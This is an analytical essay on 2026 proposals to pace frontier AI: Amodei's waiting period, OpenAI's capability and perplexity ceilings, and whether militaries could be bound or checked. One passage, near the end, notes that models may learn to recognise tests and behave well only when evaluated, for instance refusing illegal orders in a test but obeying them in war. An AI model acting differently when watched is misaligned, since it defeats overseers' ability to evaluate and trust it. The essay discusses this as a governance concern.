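In late 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed limits on AI development itself. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) divides such limits into three kinds. Input limits reduce the resources that go into building AI, safety gates require developers to meet a standard before they continue, and speed limits cap progress over a given period. Leicht thinks slower progress could help people who defend computer networks even without new safety rules, because they might otherwise still be dealing with one powerful model when an open version of it appears.

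#### Amodei's speed limit

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the overall pace of the most advanced AI. Amodei opposes a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

The speed limit would be a waiting period before a company could use a new model to help build the next one. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days but announced a 14-day wait for Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026). He said the wait might get longer. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

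The value of a wait depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose a company takes T days to build each model with the help of the last one, and then waits W days. It will build 365/(T + W) models a year:

| Days to build a model | Models a year with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 73.0 | 19.2 | 4.6 |

A 14-day wait adds little delay while models take months to build, but it would prevent the most extreme acceleration. This supports Amodei's view that even a short delay is worthwhile. The table also shows what a rival could gain by ignoring the rule. If both take 30 days to build a model, a ministry that never waits gets 12 in a year, while a company that waits 75 days each time gets three or four.

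Amodei hopes that competitors will copy good practices without a law, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety policy to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then nearly always become more interested in the policy. This pressure from hiring could reach a military through its suppliers, which need the same engineers. It would have less effect on a state that can order its engineers to work.

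*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and considers the company's standards far too low to make up for that. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a reply to an earlier essay by Amodei, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, especially on the advice of the company that was winning. A leading company gains from rules that slow everyone, but it also gives up the most if it waits alone. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that people outside Anthropic responded coldly to the November proposals.

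#### OpenAI's ceiling

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. They wrote that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and that cautious companies need shared rules to avoid being left behind.

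OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants AI companies to stop at an agreed score until they reach a definite milestone in monitoring AI, such as a replacement for the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. The suggested score is the logarithm of perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower scores mean better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.7.

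Companies can't yet compare their scores. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces than OpenAI's do, which lowers the score for each piece. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss (the sum of its prediction errors) of 900. The model that divides the passage into 1,000 pieces scores 0.9, while the one that divides it into 1,250 scores 0.72, which looks like a large advance. Measuring the loss per letter would fix this, but each company also tests its models on its own private code.

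Even a fair score would miss much of a model's ability. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same score of about 0.904, but rate 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of ability. The difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Kaplan warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. A military could also use it to get around the limit easily, by taking a model that stopped at the agreed score and training it further for cyberattacks.

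The proposal has a bigger gap in enforcement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not state where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since the proposal is meant to start a negotiation, but it does not yet set a limit that a ministry could break.

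#### Whether either would bind a military

Both proposals are aimed at AI companies, as is the main American agreement so far. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

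Limits on AI companies would indirectly limit the Pentagon, which buys its most capable AI from them. But the limits would also give the Pentagon a reason to build its own AI or ask for an exemption. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* acknowledges that countries have a growing security interest in having the most capable systems.

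An American law could not bind China either. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while restricting Chinese access to advanced chips. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. The gap in chips supports this view, but a single 90-day wait could use up the lead that the best public models have over China's best open-weight model. China also has less reason to accept limits from a country that is using chip restrictions to stay ahead.

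### What someone would have to check

A ministry at war has every reason to break an agreement that it can break unnoticed. The proposals differ a lot in how hard that would be:

| Proposal | What others need to know | Whether they can find out now |
|---|---|---|
| AI Nanny | Its real goals, and whether any hidden rival exists | No |
| Many balanced AIs | Whether anyone has far more computing power than the rest | Partly, because large data centres are visible |
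| Deals between AIs | Which code is running and how it will behave | No, unless the code is very simple |
| Law-following AI | Whether it would refuse a real illegal order | Partly, through tests, if the owner allows them |
| Circuit breakers | Whether the opponent's AI would really stop | No |
| AI cartel | Whether any military AI lacks the mark | No |
| Waiting period | Whether a new model is helping to build the next | Partly, if evaluators work inside the company |
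| Perplexity limit | Every developer's score on the same secret text | No, but a shared test could change this |

Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising when someone is testing them, which would also make tests of law-following AI less reliable. An AI that recognised the test might refuse every illegal order in it but still obey one in a war.

Evaluators inside a company can read its messages, watch its training runs and question its staff. Anthropic agreed to such checks in October 2026. No defence ministry has offered foreign evaluators such access, and it seems very unlikely that one would during a war. Compliance with the pacing proposals is therefore harder to check in a classified military project than in the companies that volunteered for them.

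Chips may offer a way to check compliance with an agreement without revealing secret work. In principle, a chip could record how much computing power went into training a model, or stop working unless an international body regularly renewed its licence. Countries that agreed to this would have to trust the chips' makers, and the international body would have to find the millions of chips already in use without such controls. A ministry that expected an agreement could stockpile chips without controls beforehand.
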